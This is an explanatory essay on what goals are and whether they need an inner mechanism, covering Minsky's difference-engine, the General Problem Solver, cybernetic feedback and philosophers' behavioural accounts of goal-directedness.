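# Do goals need a mechanism? Active goals, implicit goals and why goals evolved

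## What a goal is, and what it would mean for one to be explicit

A goal is a result toward which a system's activity tends. In this broad sense, a thermostat has a goal, since it returns a room to the set temperature after someone opens a window. So does a bacterium that swims toward food, and so does a person rushing to catch a train who finds the main entrance shut and uses the side one. All of them reach an end despite disturbance. The person also seems to have the goal in mind, since she can say which train she wants and stops running if she learns that it left early. It would be odd to say that the bacterium has its goal in mind, and the thermostat is harder to classify than it seems.

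Discussions of such cases often mix up three questions. The first is whether having a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour or in something inside the system that produces the pattern. The second is whether the goal must be explicit, in the sense that some inner state holds it. The third is why beings with goals exist at all. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, answered the first by saying that to have an active goal is to run a process that keeps detecting differences from a target and reducing them. A familiar answer to the third is that beings without goals died out because they could not compete. Accepting an answer to one question does not commit anyone to a particular answer to another. Someone could hold that goals are purely a matter of behaviour and still find that every animal with complicated goals keeps them in an inner state. And if natural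 selection favours animals that reach food, we cannot infer from that alone what goes on inside them.

### Persistence, plasticity and active goals

Most accounts of goal-directed behaviour start from two properties that philosophers of biology worked out in the 1940s and 1950s. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same result by different causal paths or from different starting points (Tugby, 2024, *Teleology*). Persistence is the ability to get back on course when something interferes. A homing missile has both, since it can start from many positions and turns when its target turns. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, the human body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 percent by making up for gains and losses (Okasha, 2022, *Goal Attributions in Biology*). The value at which a regulating system holds a quantity is its set point.

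An experimenter can test for both properties without knowing anything about the system's mechanism. She guesses at a goal, puts the system in new situations and watches whether its behaviour shifts so as to reach that goal. Both properties also come in degrees. A ball in a bowl, for example, shows slight persistence because it rolls back to the bottom after a nudge. Nagel added a further condition to exclude such cases. Tugby is not sure the condition is needed, and suggests we could instead call the ball goal-directed to a lesser degree than the missile.

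An active goal is one that currently drives what the system does. The woman running for her train may also intend to learn Italian, but that intention is stored and does not explain why she is running. Likewise, a heating system with the power off has no active goal, even if its dial points to 20 degrees.

### Goals and functions

A function is the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait, or for which someone designed a device. Many things have functions but no goals, such as coat pegs and fridge magnets (Tugby's examples) or a stag's antlers (Okasha's). Functions and goals are easier to confuse when we describe behaviour. Saying that a bird's dance has the function of attracting mates sounds much the same as saying that attracting mates is its goal.

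In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave an example in which goal and function differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that experiments with artificial lamps can establish this. He took the function to be a steady supply of oxygen, which varies with sunlight. Okasha accepts the distinction but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue, but oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit, and the leading hypothesis is that the daily movement keeps the plankton away from predators. The example still works, because the plankton track light but benefit from something else that goes along with it.

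Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of reaching the goal, but Okasha is less convinced. Suppose a behaviour leads to a goal, and reaching the goal leads to a benefit. If the benefit helped the animal's ancestors survive, then so did reaching the goal, and the goal could equally be called the function. Which step in this chain we call the function is partly a matter of convention. Goal and function are therefore clearly separate only in cases like the plankton, where the benefit accompanies the goal but doesn't result from it.

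Evolutionary evidence that predators shaped the plankton's daily movement is evidence about the movement's function. It does not show that the plankton's behaviour is directed at avoiding predators, and an experimenter could presumably use a lamp to lead the plankton towards them.

### "Goal-directed" in three settings

Biologists don't use the word "goal-directed" much. Okasha searched for articles from 1900 to 2021 with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords and found 14,105, only 198 of them in biology journals. Neuroscience and psychology had the largest share. Biologists still attribute goals, though, and Okasha distinguishes three settings in which they do.

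One is the mid-twentieth-century debate over the apparent purposiveness of living things. Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr disagreed about what makes a process goal-directed, but both started from a generous list, which took in the development of embryos and the regulation of body temperature as well as the salmon's return to its native stream. In each case the process reliably reaches an endpoint despite disturbance. (Okasha himself doubts that the list forms a natural class unless its members share some inner representation of the endpoint.)

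Researchers on animal cognition mean something much narrower. They call behaviour goal-directed when it stems from belief-like and desire-like states. A desire-like state is an inner state that specifies what to bring about, or ranks outcomes, and works together with information about the world. Piping plovers, for instance, feign a broken wing when a predator comes near their young, and adjust the display to the predator's position and movement. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. Whether or not she is right, her claim is about what causes the behaviour at the time.

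Finally, evolutionary biologists talk of goals when they explain why a trait evolved. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say that the workers want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha says that the bee does not really want anything. "Goal" here means the evolutionary function of the behaviour. He still thinks the idiom is useful when an animal's traits all serve the same end, but misleading when they do not. For example, an ant with a liver fluke inside it climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb serves the parasite, which needs to get into the sheep, so a biologist who treats the ant as a single agent pursuing its own survival will not understand it.

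An insect flying toward a light counts as goal-directed in the older debate, but in research on animal cognition it is a standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed. An evolutionary biologist who asked about its goal would be asking what advantage such flight gave the insect's ancestors. Two people who disagree about whether insects have goals may therefore just mean different things by "goal".

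### Explicit and implicit goals

A goal is explicit when it is represented by an identifiable inner state that someone could change separately, and changing that state would change the system's behaviour. A goal is implicit when an observer can infer it from the system's behaviour or design, but no separate inner state represents it.

By this definition a thermostat has an explicit goal. The dial setting is a distinct part of the device, and changing it alone changes the room temperature. A thermal switch with no dial can also keep something near a set temperature, because its metal strip bends away from its contact at a temperature set at the factory. But the same strip both senses the temperature and determines the target, so the target has no separate part and the goal is implicit. This difference does not depend on consciousness. Steiner (2005) makes a similar point about people in *Mental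 Explicitness*, noting that most of what the human visual system processes never becomes conscious, and that a content can be explicit in the brain without the person explicitly knowing it.

The requirement that behaviour must change excludes states that only describe a goal, which the system may not have. For example, an unconnected display that reads "20 degrees" is a separate state that anyone can alter, but altering it does nothing.

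Philosophers have proposed rival tests of explicitness, mostly for knowledge and rules, but the tests apply well enough to goals. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, counted a content as explicit when a distinct physical unit encodes it by its form, roughly as a written sentence does. Andy Clark, Hugh Clapin and David Kirsh looked instead at whether other processes can read the content. For Clark, explicitness depends on how easily the system can use the information and in how many different ways. Kirsh stressed speed of access, although he still wanted the states that carry different contents to be easily separable. The definition above includes another test, which is whether one can change a single content and leave the rest as it was.

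Steiner describes a case on which these philosophers disagree. In an artificial neural network, and plausibly in a brain, much of what the system has learned is stored in the strengths of the connections between units, and the same connections store many things at once. An item that the system is not using but could easily call up has no physical unit to itself, so for Fodor and Pylyshyn it is not explicit. Clark and Clapin count it as explicit because it is readily available. If the item were a goal, the network might apply it to every task it meets, yet an engineer might be unable to alter it without disturbing much else, since each connection also serves other contents. The thermostat's dial setting, by contrast, is separate and can be changed on its own, but only one switch uses it.

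Steiner thinks the access test gives the wrong answer in cases rather like the dial. Some parts of the mind seem to use distinct states that have real effects but that the rest of the mind cannot access, and it is strange to deny that anything in those parts is explicit. He also objects that the test fails to distinguish what a system could use from what it is using. For goals, this is the difference between a stored goal and an active one. He proposes that explicitness requires a distinct structure, occurring at the time, whose function is to carry the content. The structure may share neurons with many others, as long as it does not coincide completely with another one. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

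Some compromise of this kind seems right for goals, since a state could be spread over a whole network and still be separable from neighbouring states. The test of changing one content alone also has the advantage that an experimenter can carry it out, by altering the candidate state and checking whether the behaviour moves to the new target.

### The form of a goal

If a system does hold its goal in an inner state, that state could take several forms. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, sort these forms using a distinction from linguistics. A goal's syntax is its form, including how it combines with other goals. Its semantics, or meaning, is a ranking of ways of behaving, on the account they develop in most detail. Classical planning programs express a goal as a condition that a situation either meets or doesn't, in effect a target state. In reinforcement learning,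 where a system learns from the consequences of its actions, the goal takes the form of a reward, a number for each experience, and the system aims to accumulate as much reward as possible. A system could also hold a ranking directly, as a preference for some outcomes over others.

Goals stated in different forms may describe the same behaviour. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. The two call for much the same conduct, but someone who wants to cook can start planning from a single dish, while someone who wants not to eat out has every restaurant in town to avoid. Numerical goals can also be written in different ways. Doubling every utility (the number that stands for how good an outcome is), or adding 100 to each, doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, so a utility of 7 means nothing without other utilities to compare it with.

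Intermediate goals are a less obvious case. A runner who hopes to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours might reward herself for each day on which she beats the previous day's time. With that reward alone, her best policy is to slip back and improve again, over and over. Andrew Ng and colleagues found the remedy in 1999. Give each state *s* a level Φ(*s*), and let the bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* be

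Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

leaving aside any discount on later rewards. Slipping back now costs exactly what the recovery earns, every round trip adds up to zero, and the best behaviour is what it was before anyone added the bonuses. The inner state is quite different and the behaviour it calls for is the same.

This interchangeability has limits. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that a reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express every way of dividing behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, a robot might pass through two rooms, turning left or right in each, with its behaviour acceptable only if it turns the same way both times. For left-left to beat left-right, a left turn in the second room must earn more than a right turn, but for right-right to beat right-left, that left turn must earn less, so no choice of rewards works.

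Abel and Ho assume that goals are representations, so their argument cannot settle whether a system needs a representation to have a goal. It does limit what anyone can infer from behaviour, because if a target state and a reward can produce the same behaviour, then behaviour that fits a reward is weak evidence that the system contains that reward. An inner process could also compare the present situation with a target state, as Minsky's definition requires, whereas a ranking alone only places one course of action above another and gives the process no difference to reduce.

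## The view that having an active goal is running a process that reduces differences

Minsky argued for his view of goals in two books. *7.8 Difference-Engines* and *7.9 Intentions* are short sections of *The Society of Mind* (1986), which explains a mind as a large collection of simple processes called agents. *6.3 Intentions and Goals*, from *The Emotion Machine* (2006), has the fuller argument, in which Minsky answers imaginary critics who interrupt him.

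### Minsky's argument

Minsky objects that defining a goal as a thing one wants to achieve leaves us asking what wanting is, and the usual answers use words like desire, purpose or craving, which raise the same question again. He thinks this happens whenever people explain one psychological word by another, because they never describe the underlying machinery. He proposes that a person seems to have a goal when she keeps using techniques that are likely to change her present situation into some other particular condition. That leaves the engineering question of what kind of machine could do this.

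His answer is a machine with three properties. It has an aim, meaning a description of a possible future situation and an ability to recognise some differences between that situation and the present one. It has resourcefulness, meaning a stock of methods that may reduce those kinds of difference. And it has persistence, because it keeps applying the methods. The requirements in *7.8 Difference-Engines* are nearly the same but read more like building instructions. The machine must contain a description of a "desired" situation, differences between that and the actual situation must arouse various subagents, and each subagent must act in a way that tends to shrink the difference that aroused it. Minsky calls such a machine a difference-engine. (Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century calculating machine of the same name has nothing to do with it.)

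Minsky doesn't need the word "desired", which might seem to bring wanting back into his account. The description counts as the target because the rest of the machine works to make the situation fit it, so nothing in the description has to mark it as desired. The objection applies more strongly to *23.1 A World of Differences*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, where he calls goals ways of representing the changes we might like to make, but he can do without "like" for the same reason.

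Minsky explains why the description matters with an imaginary agent called Builder, which stacks blocks into towers. If you take its blocks away, it takes them back, and if you knock the tower down, it builds another. This makes Builder look as if it wants a tower, though all it does is find blocks and put them on top of other blocks. Minsky says that before agreeing that it wants a tower, we would have to make sure that it contains something like an image or description of one. Without a description, Builder could not detect that a tower was finished or that it was the wrong shape. On this view, persistent behaviour is not enough for a goal, so an observer who only watches Builder at work cannot tell whether it has one.

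According to *6.3 Intentions and Goals*, an imagined description becomes an active goal when a process is running that keeps changing conditions until they fit the description. Someone can therefore picture herself in New York without having the goal of going there. Minsky says that having an active goal "amounts to" running a process like a difference-engine, and he suspects that many of these run at once in every human brain. They range from low-level processes that regulate body temperature, which we do not recognise as goals because we cannot observe them in ourselves, to high-level efforts to become more like the people we wish we were.

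He also uses the account to explain why a strong urge can feel like a physical force. Forces and goals both have a direction and a strength, and both resist being deflected. When one of our goals conflicts with our higher values, the part of the mind that reflects on what we are doing notices something that resists every attempt to stop it. The urge then seems to come from outside, even though it is our own.

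### Feedback and the test-operate-test-exit loop

Explaining purpose in terms of differences goes back to the Second World War. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as a system reducing the difference between how things are and how they are meant to be.

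Wiener and Bigelow published the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a short philosophical paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They argue that only some machines are purposeful. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement doesn't work toward a final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is different, because the margin of error between the torpedo and the target controls what the torpedo does. Engineers call this negative feedback, since signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise overshoot it.

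Feedback can also fail by making errors larger. Suppose a machine chases a moving light and overshoots. The light then makes it turn back more strongly, so it overshoots further on the other side, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with what happens in patients who have a disease of the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

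Some purposeful movements are too fast for feedback. When a snake strikes at a frog, a signal from the snake's eyes would probably not get through its nervous system in time to change the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore list a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. The two statements are consistent only if the signals from the goal can arrive before the movement begins.

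This account differs from Minsky's in two ways. It deliberately leaves out what is inside the system, and calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. It also relies on signals from the goal, which works for a ship or a frog but not for a tower that nobody has built yet. Minsky says that a goal-driven system behaves as though it were concerned with something that does not yet exist, and his machine uses an inner description in place of that thing.

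The feedback account still has defenders. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative-feedback systems, each controlling some part of what the organism perceives.

The psychologists George Miller and Eugene Galanter and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram brought feedback into the study of human action in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). Psychologists at the time commonly treated the reflex, in which a stimulus triggers a response, as the basic unit of behaviour. Miller, Galanter and Pribram instead proposed a loop they called test-operate-test-exit, or TOTE. For example, a carpenter hammering a nail tests whether its head is flush with the wood. If it sticks up, she hammers and tests again, and she stops when it is flush. The response in this loop depends on a mismatch between the situation and a standard, which in this case is a flush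 nail.

The loops can also contain other loops. The "operate" part of the nail loop consists of two smaller loops, one that lifts the hammer until it is up and one that brings it down until it strikes. This nesting lets a simple feedback device produce long, organised sequences of action. The loop does not explain how the carpenter chose hammering in the first place, because its test detects only that the nail is not yet flush and it has only one operation to apply. For a machine to be resourceful in Minsky's sense, the test has to identify the kind of mismatch, and the machine has to use that information to choose among several methods.

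### The General Problem Solver

Minsky thought that the General Problem Solver, or GPS, was the first machine to show aim, resourcefulness and persistence clearly. Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon developed this computer program in the late 1950s to imitate people. It was supposed to follow the same steps as college students who had solved logic problems while thinking aloud. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) explains that the program is called general because its problem-solving method is separate from the subject matter.

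To apply GPS to a subject, someone has to specify the objects, the operators that turn one object into another, and the kinds of difference that can exist between objects. In chess, for example, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. The user also ranks the differences by difficulty and supplies a table that shows which operators affect which differences. In outline, the program then works as follows:

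1. Compare the present object with the target. If they match, stop.
2. If they differ in several ways, take the most important difference.
3. Look up an operator that affects this kind of difference.
4. If the operator fits the present object, apply it and go back to step 1 with the result. If it doesn't fit, set up a subgoal of turning the present object into one that the operator accepts, and start at step 1 for that subgoal.
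5. If the subgoal fails, or looks no easier than the goal it was supposed to serve, abandon it and try the next operator in the table. If there are no operators left, the goal has failed, and the program goes back to the goal above it and tries another operator there.

Newell and colleagues call this means-ends analysis. The program applies the same steps to every subgoal as to the original goal, so it can break a problem into as many layers as necessary.

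In one trace from symbolic logic, the program rejects a subgoal and tries another rule. It starts with "R and (if not P then Q)" and has to derive "(Q or P) and R". It ranks differences in the whole expression ahead of differences inside its parts, so it first finds that R is on the wrong side and applies a rule that swaps the two sides. It then finds "if … then" where the target has "or". The first rule in the table that affects this difference only works on an expression that already contains "or". To use it, the program would have to turn the "if … then" into an "or", which is the difference it is trying to remove. It rejects this subgoal and tries the next rule, which rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q". A final swap gives "Q or P", and the expressions match. The program set up 16 goals and subgoals to find this three-rule solution, and 33 for a simple trigonometric identity.

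### The drive to the nursery school

Newell and colleagues also illustrate the method with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance. A car changes distance, but his won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and he can use a telephone to tell the staff he needs one. *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a set of course notes, turns the story into a problem for a simplified version of the program. At the start, the son is at home, the car needs a battery, and the parent has money and a phone book.

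| Difference to remove | Operator | What must be true first | What it undoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son is not at school | Drive son to school | Son is at home; car works | Son is at home |
| Car does not work | Shop installs battery | Car needs battery; shop knows the problem; shop has money | Nothing |
| Shop does not know the problem | Tell shop the problem | Parent is in contact with shop | Nothing |
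| Parent is not in contact with shop | Telephone shop | Parent knows the number | Nothing |
| Parent does not know the number | Look up number | Parent has phone book | Nothing |
| Shop does not have the money | Give shop money | Parent has money | Parent has money |

The program compares the start with the target and finds that the son is not at school. Driving is the operator that removes this difference. It needs the son to be at home, which he is, and the car to work, which it doesn't, so a working car becomes a subgoal. The table lists installing a battery as the operator for that. The car does need a battery, but the shop doesn't know about the problem, so telling the shop becomes a subgoal, then telephoning, and then finding the number. The parent already has a phone book, so looking up the number is the first operator that the program can apply.

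It then works back up. The parent looks up the number, telephones, and explains the problem. The shop still has no money, so paying it becomes another subgoal, and he does. The shop installs the battery, and he drives his son to school. The program selected driving first and put it last in the plan. Both Minsky and the course notes quote Aristotle's remark that people who deliberate start from the end and work back to the first thing they can do, which they discover last.

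The original difference stayed the same through the first five actions, because the boy remained at home until the last action. Each of those five actions removed only a difference that belonged to a subgoal.

The same example shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose the parent has two goals, to have money and to have his son at school, and the simplified program takes them in that order. It checks that he has money and moves on. It then spends the money on the battery and never checks again, so it reports success although the first goal is no longer met. In the opposite order, it gets the boy to school, finds no way to get the money back, and reports that there is no solution. The program can also get stuck in a loop. If the first way it finds to get a phone number is to telephone a friend and ask, it needs the friend's number, for which it might telephone another friend, and so on, although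 the phone book is within reach. The course notes take these flaws from Peter Norvig's textbook *Paradigms of Artificial Intelligence Programming* and warn that the original GPS did not necessarily share them. The trace from logic supports the warning, because there the program rejected a subgoal that was no easier than the goal above it, which prevents some loops.

### Minsky's replies to his critics

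An imaginary student in *6.3 Intentions and Goals* asks whether a goal really needs a representation of the desired situation, or whether a list of desired properties would be enough. Minsky replies that this is a matter of degree, since nobody could specify every aspect of a situation. The description might be a rough sketch of a scene, a few properties, or just one. This is sensible, but it greatly weakens the requirement. If a single property is enough, then a number on a dial is a description of a desired situation, and the thermostat from the previous section meets the condition that Builder failed.

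The student also suggests that the difference-engine is a "wanting machine" and that the goal is only its aim, the description. Minsky answers with his distinction between an imagined description and an active goal, and adds that everyday language is poorly suited to such distinctions. He and the student seem to agree that there is a description and a process that works on it. Ordinary speakers use "goal" for either, as when we say that a goal is written on a whiteboard or that a goal kept someone up all night. One clear advantage of the student's usage is that two people can share a goal without sharing a process.

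Another critic, the Romanticist, objects that none of this explains the joy of success or the distress of failure. Minsky agrees. He thinks that wanting covers too many ideas for any single account, and claims only that the difference-engine captures more of the everyday concept than any other description he has seen. Earlier, in *7.8 Difference-Engines*, he went further and said that ambition, frustration and disappointment come from interactions among the many agencies involved in pursuing a goal, and are not really aspects of goals themselves. That would explain how a thermostat could have a goal without being disappointed. But Minsky gives no evidence for it, and someone who thinks that caring about the outcome is part of having a goal will feel that he is describing something else.

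The remaining objections are about having several differences at once. The student asks whether the machine can work on them all together. Minsky says that different parts of the brain might, but that Newell and Simon found it usually best to remove the most significant difference first, because that is likely to change many of the others. The student then objects that reducing one difference could make all the others worse, as when a child called Carol, who is building an arch, puts a block where it prevents her from finishing. Minsky concedes that this is a severe limitation of the program.

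The limitation shows up with as few as three blocks. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the aim is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that deals with one goal at a time might start with A on B. It takes C off A and puts A on B, but now it can't put B on C without taking A off again. If it starts with B on C, it buries A under both of the other blocks. The solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. To find it, the program has to plan for both goals together. Futrelle (1994), in a review of Norvig's *Paradigms of Artificial Intelligence Programming*, says that problems with blocks like these bring out fundamental limitations of the GPS approach.

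### Short-term losses and planning

Minsky attributes the trouble to the fact that a difference-engine by itself cannot plan several steps ahead, so it can't accept a short-term loss for a larger gain later. In his simplified version of the program, if a step makes things worse, the system goes back and tries something else.

For example, suppose a woman is standing on a river bank, directly opposite a shop 50 metres away on the other side. The nearest bridge is 400 metres upstream, so to reach the shop she has to walk to the bridge, cross it and walk back. When she gets to the bridge she is about 403 metres from the shop, eight times as far as when she started. If she measured her progress by her distance from the shop and went back whenever it grew, she would never leave her starting point.

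GPS can handle this case better than Minsky's description suggests. Newell and colleagues state that removing a difficult difference is worthwhile even if it introduces easier ones. Suppose the list of differences ranks being on the wrong side of the river above distance, and the table links that difference to the operator "cross the bridge". Crossing requires being at the bridge, so getting there becomes a subgoal, and walking away from the shop to reach it counts as progress. But the foresight comes from whoever wrote the ranking and the table. With a poor ranking, or a table that doesn't mention bridges, the program would fail to cross the river.

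A planner predicts where a whole sequence of steps would lead and compares that result with the target, rather than checking only whether the next step brings the situation closer. It can therefore choose the walk to the bridge, even though the first step brings it no closer to the target. Planning requires a model of what each action would do, which a bare loop of feedback and correction does not need.

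The 1943 paper contains traces of this idea. Rosenblueth and colleagues note that a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to. The cat is reducing a predicted difference. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict both the target's path and the stone's.

Newell and colleagues gave GPS a planning method. In logic problems, the program can ignore some details of an expression, such as the order of its parts and whether they are joined by "and" or "or". Four of the twelve rules then have no effect and can be left out, which makes the problem smaller. The solution to this smaller problem serves as a plan for solving the full one.

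People also need plans because their reactions are slow. Minsky (2005), in *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft of the same chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, considers a woman named Joan who reaches for a ringing telephone. She takes about a fifth of a second to react to something unexpected, so continuous feedback cannot guide her hand, though many people suppose it does. She can only revise her plan for what her hand will do next, so she has to plan to slow it and shape her grip before she touches the phone.

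Joan appears again in *6.3 Intentions and Goals*, where she is in Boston and has to present a proposal in New York the next day. Two of the differences she has to remove are the 200 miles to the meeting and the unfinished presentation, and each becomes a subgoal. She first decides to fly, but changes her mind after thinking through the trip, including parking and security lines. The flight takes about an hour and the train takes four, but she can work on the train. Minsky tells the story to show how a difference-engine generates subgoals. In its most interesting step, Joan compares two complete plans that would both get her to New York and picks the one that leaves her more time to work, which the simple loop couldn't do.

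Joan's planning counts as a difference-reducing process only if the term covers any process that compares actual or predicted situations with a target and chooses actions accordingly. Minsky's phrase "Difference Engine-like" allows this broader reading. It is the more plausible one, because it would be odd if someone lost her goal whenever she stopped correcting errors and started to plan. But it is also less specific about the mechanism, since a program could satisfy it without ranking differences or looking up operators in a table.

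### Is running the process the same as having the goal?

The woman in the previous section, who intends to learn Italian but is now running for a train, is a test case for the identity claim. No process is reducing the difference between the Italian she knows and the Italian she would like to know. If having a goal just is running such a process, she doesn't have this goal, nor does anyone have it while asleep. Minsky says at one point that "having a goal" can mean that a difference-engine is actively at work, but his final, more careful statement concerns only active goals, so it allows dormant ones.

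But then something has to distinguish a dormant goal from a mere idea. Suppose the woman has also imagined speaking Greek, without intending to learn it. She has two descriptions in memory and no process working on either. The natural answer is that if she had a free evening or saw an advertisement for a language class, she would start working on her Italian and do nothing about her Greek. A dormant goal is then a description that is set up to start a difference-reducing process under certain conditions. Minsky could accept this, but his account of active goals would then need a second part explaining what makes a stored description ready to take control. He lists what makes certain goals active now among the questions that his three properties should help to answer.

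GPS shows that a goal can be active because it controls which subgoals the system pursues, even when no current action reduces the difference that defines it. While the parent is on the phone to the repair shop, nothing he does brings his son any closer to school. But getting the boy to school is clearly still an active goal, because it is the reason for the call and he would hang up if a neighbour offered them a lift. The program keeps the original goal on record while it works on the subgoals, and returns to it when they are done.

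Goals that are already met need similar treatment. A guard whose job is to keep a door shut has an active goal all night, even if nobody touches the door and there is never a difference to reduce. The account can cover this case if checking for differences counts as running the process. The snake in mid-strike is a harder case because its movement is too fast to correct. One could say its goal is active because an earlier comparison launched the strike and the snake will probably look for its prey again if it misses.

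Goals without a target are the most serious problem for this view. A prospector who wants as much gold as possible has no final condition to compare with his present one. His goal only ranks outcomes, so it gives the process no difference to reduce. We could suppose that he always aims at slightly more gold than he has and raises the target each time he reaches it. That might describe his behaviour well, but it adds targets he may never have had in mind. The identity claim therefore works best for goals of bringing about or maintaining a specifiable condition. Many goals are like this, including most of Minsky's examples, but no one has shown that all are.

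The opposite worry is that, on this account, too many things would have goals. A ball rolling down a slope seems to try to get around obstacles, and someone who knew nothing about gravity might think its goal was to reach the bottom. In *7.9 Intentions* Minsky first denies this, because the ball, like Builder, has no sense of where it is going. But a few lines later he says it is futile to ask whether difference-engines "really" want anything. He credits the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert with showing that one can predict the ball's path perfectly by treating it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. In Minsky's view, we should use the word "goal" wherever it gives us a simpler description than the machinery would.

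These two remarks are hard to reconcile. If a system has a goal whenever it is useful to describe it as a difference-engine, then Builder has one too, and we didn't need to look inside it for a description of a tower. If we do need to look inside, then a successful prediction doesn't show that the ball has a goal. The description also fits the physics only loosely. A ball rolling without friction exchanges height for speed while its total energy stays the same, so it needs friction to come to rest at a low point.

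The answer is clearer if we check the ball against Minsky's own instructions for building a difference-engine. The target of least energy is described in the physicist's calculation but nowhere in the ball. The ball also has no subagents that differences could arouse and no alternative methods. If it rolls into a hollow halfway down the hill, it stays there, while even a simple difference-engine would try its other operators before giving up. So the ball doesn't count as having a goal if we take the instructions seriously, and they give the identity claim its content. The same is true of a marble in a bowl, though some philosophers who define goals by behaviour would disagree.

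In his reply to the Romanticist, Minsky concedes that many things people do come from processes with no goals at all, or with goals of which they are unaware, so he does not claim that all behaviour comes from difference-engines. (His claim that people without goals became extinct is about why we have goals.) The concession makes his view more believable, since a person may flinch at a loud noise without comparing anything with a target. It also means that the two easiest kinds of evidence, a person's own report and the usefulness of what she does, cannot settle whether she has an active goal. She may report no goal while a process in her brain has one. And a useful action, such as blinking when dust blows towards the eye, may come from a process that contains no description of its result.

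## The dispute over whether behaviour or an inner state makes a process goal-directed

Minsky's agent Builder rebuilds its tower whenever someone knocks it down, but by his test it has no goal, because nothing inside it describes a tower. Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, writing between 1950 and the late 1970s, would have said from its behaviour alone that it has one. They held that a process is goal-directed if an organised system shows plasticity and persistence with respect to some outcome, whatever the system is made of. Their opponents replied that behaviour alone cannot establish what a system's goal is, or even whether it has one.

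### The behavioural view

The behavioural view is meant to explain goals without using words that already imply them. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a disturbance as anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. With this definition, we can describe persistence, like plasticity, without mentioning trying or wanting and without requiring anything in the future to act on the present.

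On this view, a system's origin is also irrelevant to whether it is goal-directed. If the parts of a homing device came together by accident, it would still be goal-directed. A designer's intentions don't determine a system's goal either, since someone could try to build a weapon that hits soldiers and end up with one that reliably seeks out bystanders. Tugby adds that explaining the weapon's goal by its designer's intention would only explain one goal by another.

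The regulation of water in the blood is a case that suits Nagel's view well. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains that the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When a mammal drinks or sweats, both rates change, and together they bring the concentration of water back to its set point of 90 percent. Nagel could call this process goal-directed without asking whether anything in the animal represents that figure.

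### The marble in the bowl

But a marble in a bowl and a pendulum that comes to rest after each gust of wind pass the same tests. Nagel admitted that almost any process that restores a balance would count as goal-directed, which would make the concept superfluous. To exclude such cases, he added a condition from Sommerhoff called orthogonality. It requires the variables that govern the system to be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one could occur with any value of the others.

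The marble seems to fail this condition. The force that pushes it back depends on its height up the side, and nobody could change one without changing the other. Nagel's example of a system that meets the condition is the Watt governor, a device with two spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so cut its supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the spread and the speed vary together only because an engineer has linked them.

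Bedau argues that no precise version of the condition works. If it requires only that two independent variables govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because temperature changes the length of the band independently of gravity, but the rubber band doesn't give the pendulum a goal. If it requires that two independent forces restore the balance, as the kidneys and the muscles do, a steel pendulum hanging over a magnet meets it too. If the forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the blood, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water in the blood and not to each other. And if the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones, it excludes every persistent system, because the restoring forces in such a system match the disturbing ones.

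Nagel's final version allows this match as long as the system itself brings it about, through the way its parts fit together. Bedau replies that the bowl is also a structure, and that if you smash it the marble no longer returns. This is his weakest objection, because a disconnected governor still has arms that spread, while a smashed bowl leaves no restoring force that could be independent of the disturbance. He has a stronger argument against the idea that the link between disturbance and correction must be complicated. He imagines a pendulum that hangs from a balloon over an electromagnet, with a waterfall powering the magnet and traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controlling the length of the string. The pendulum still seems to have no goal, however many parts he adds.

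In his own view, the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. If an animal had an organ of balance containing a marble in a bowl, the same movement would be part of a goal-directed system because it would be good for the animal. This account fits many cases, but it makes goals depend on facts that have nothing to do with how a system works. A thermostat in an abandoned house benefits no one, but it would be strange if it had lost its goal when the last tenant moved out, since it still corrects the temperature exactly as before.

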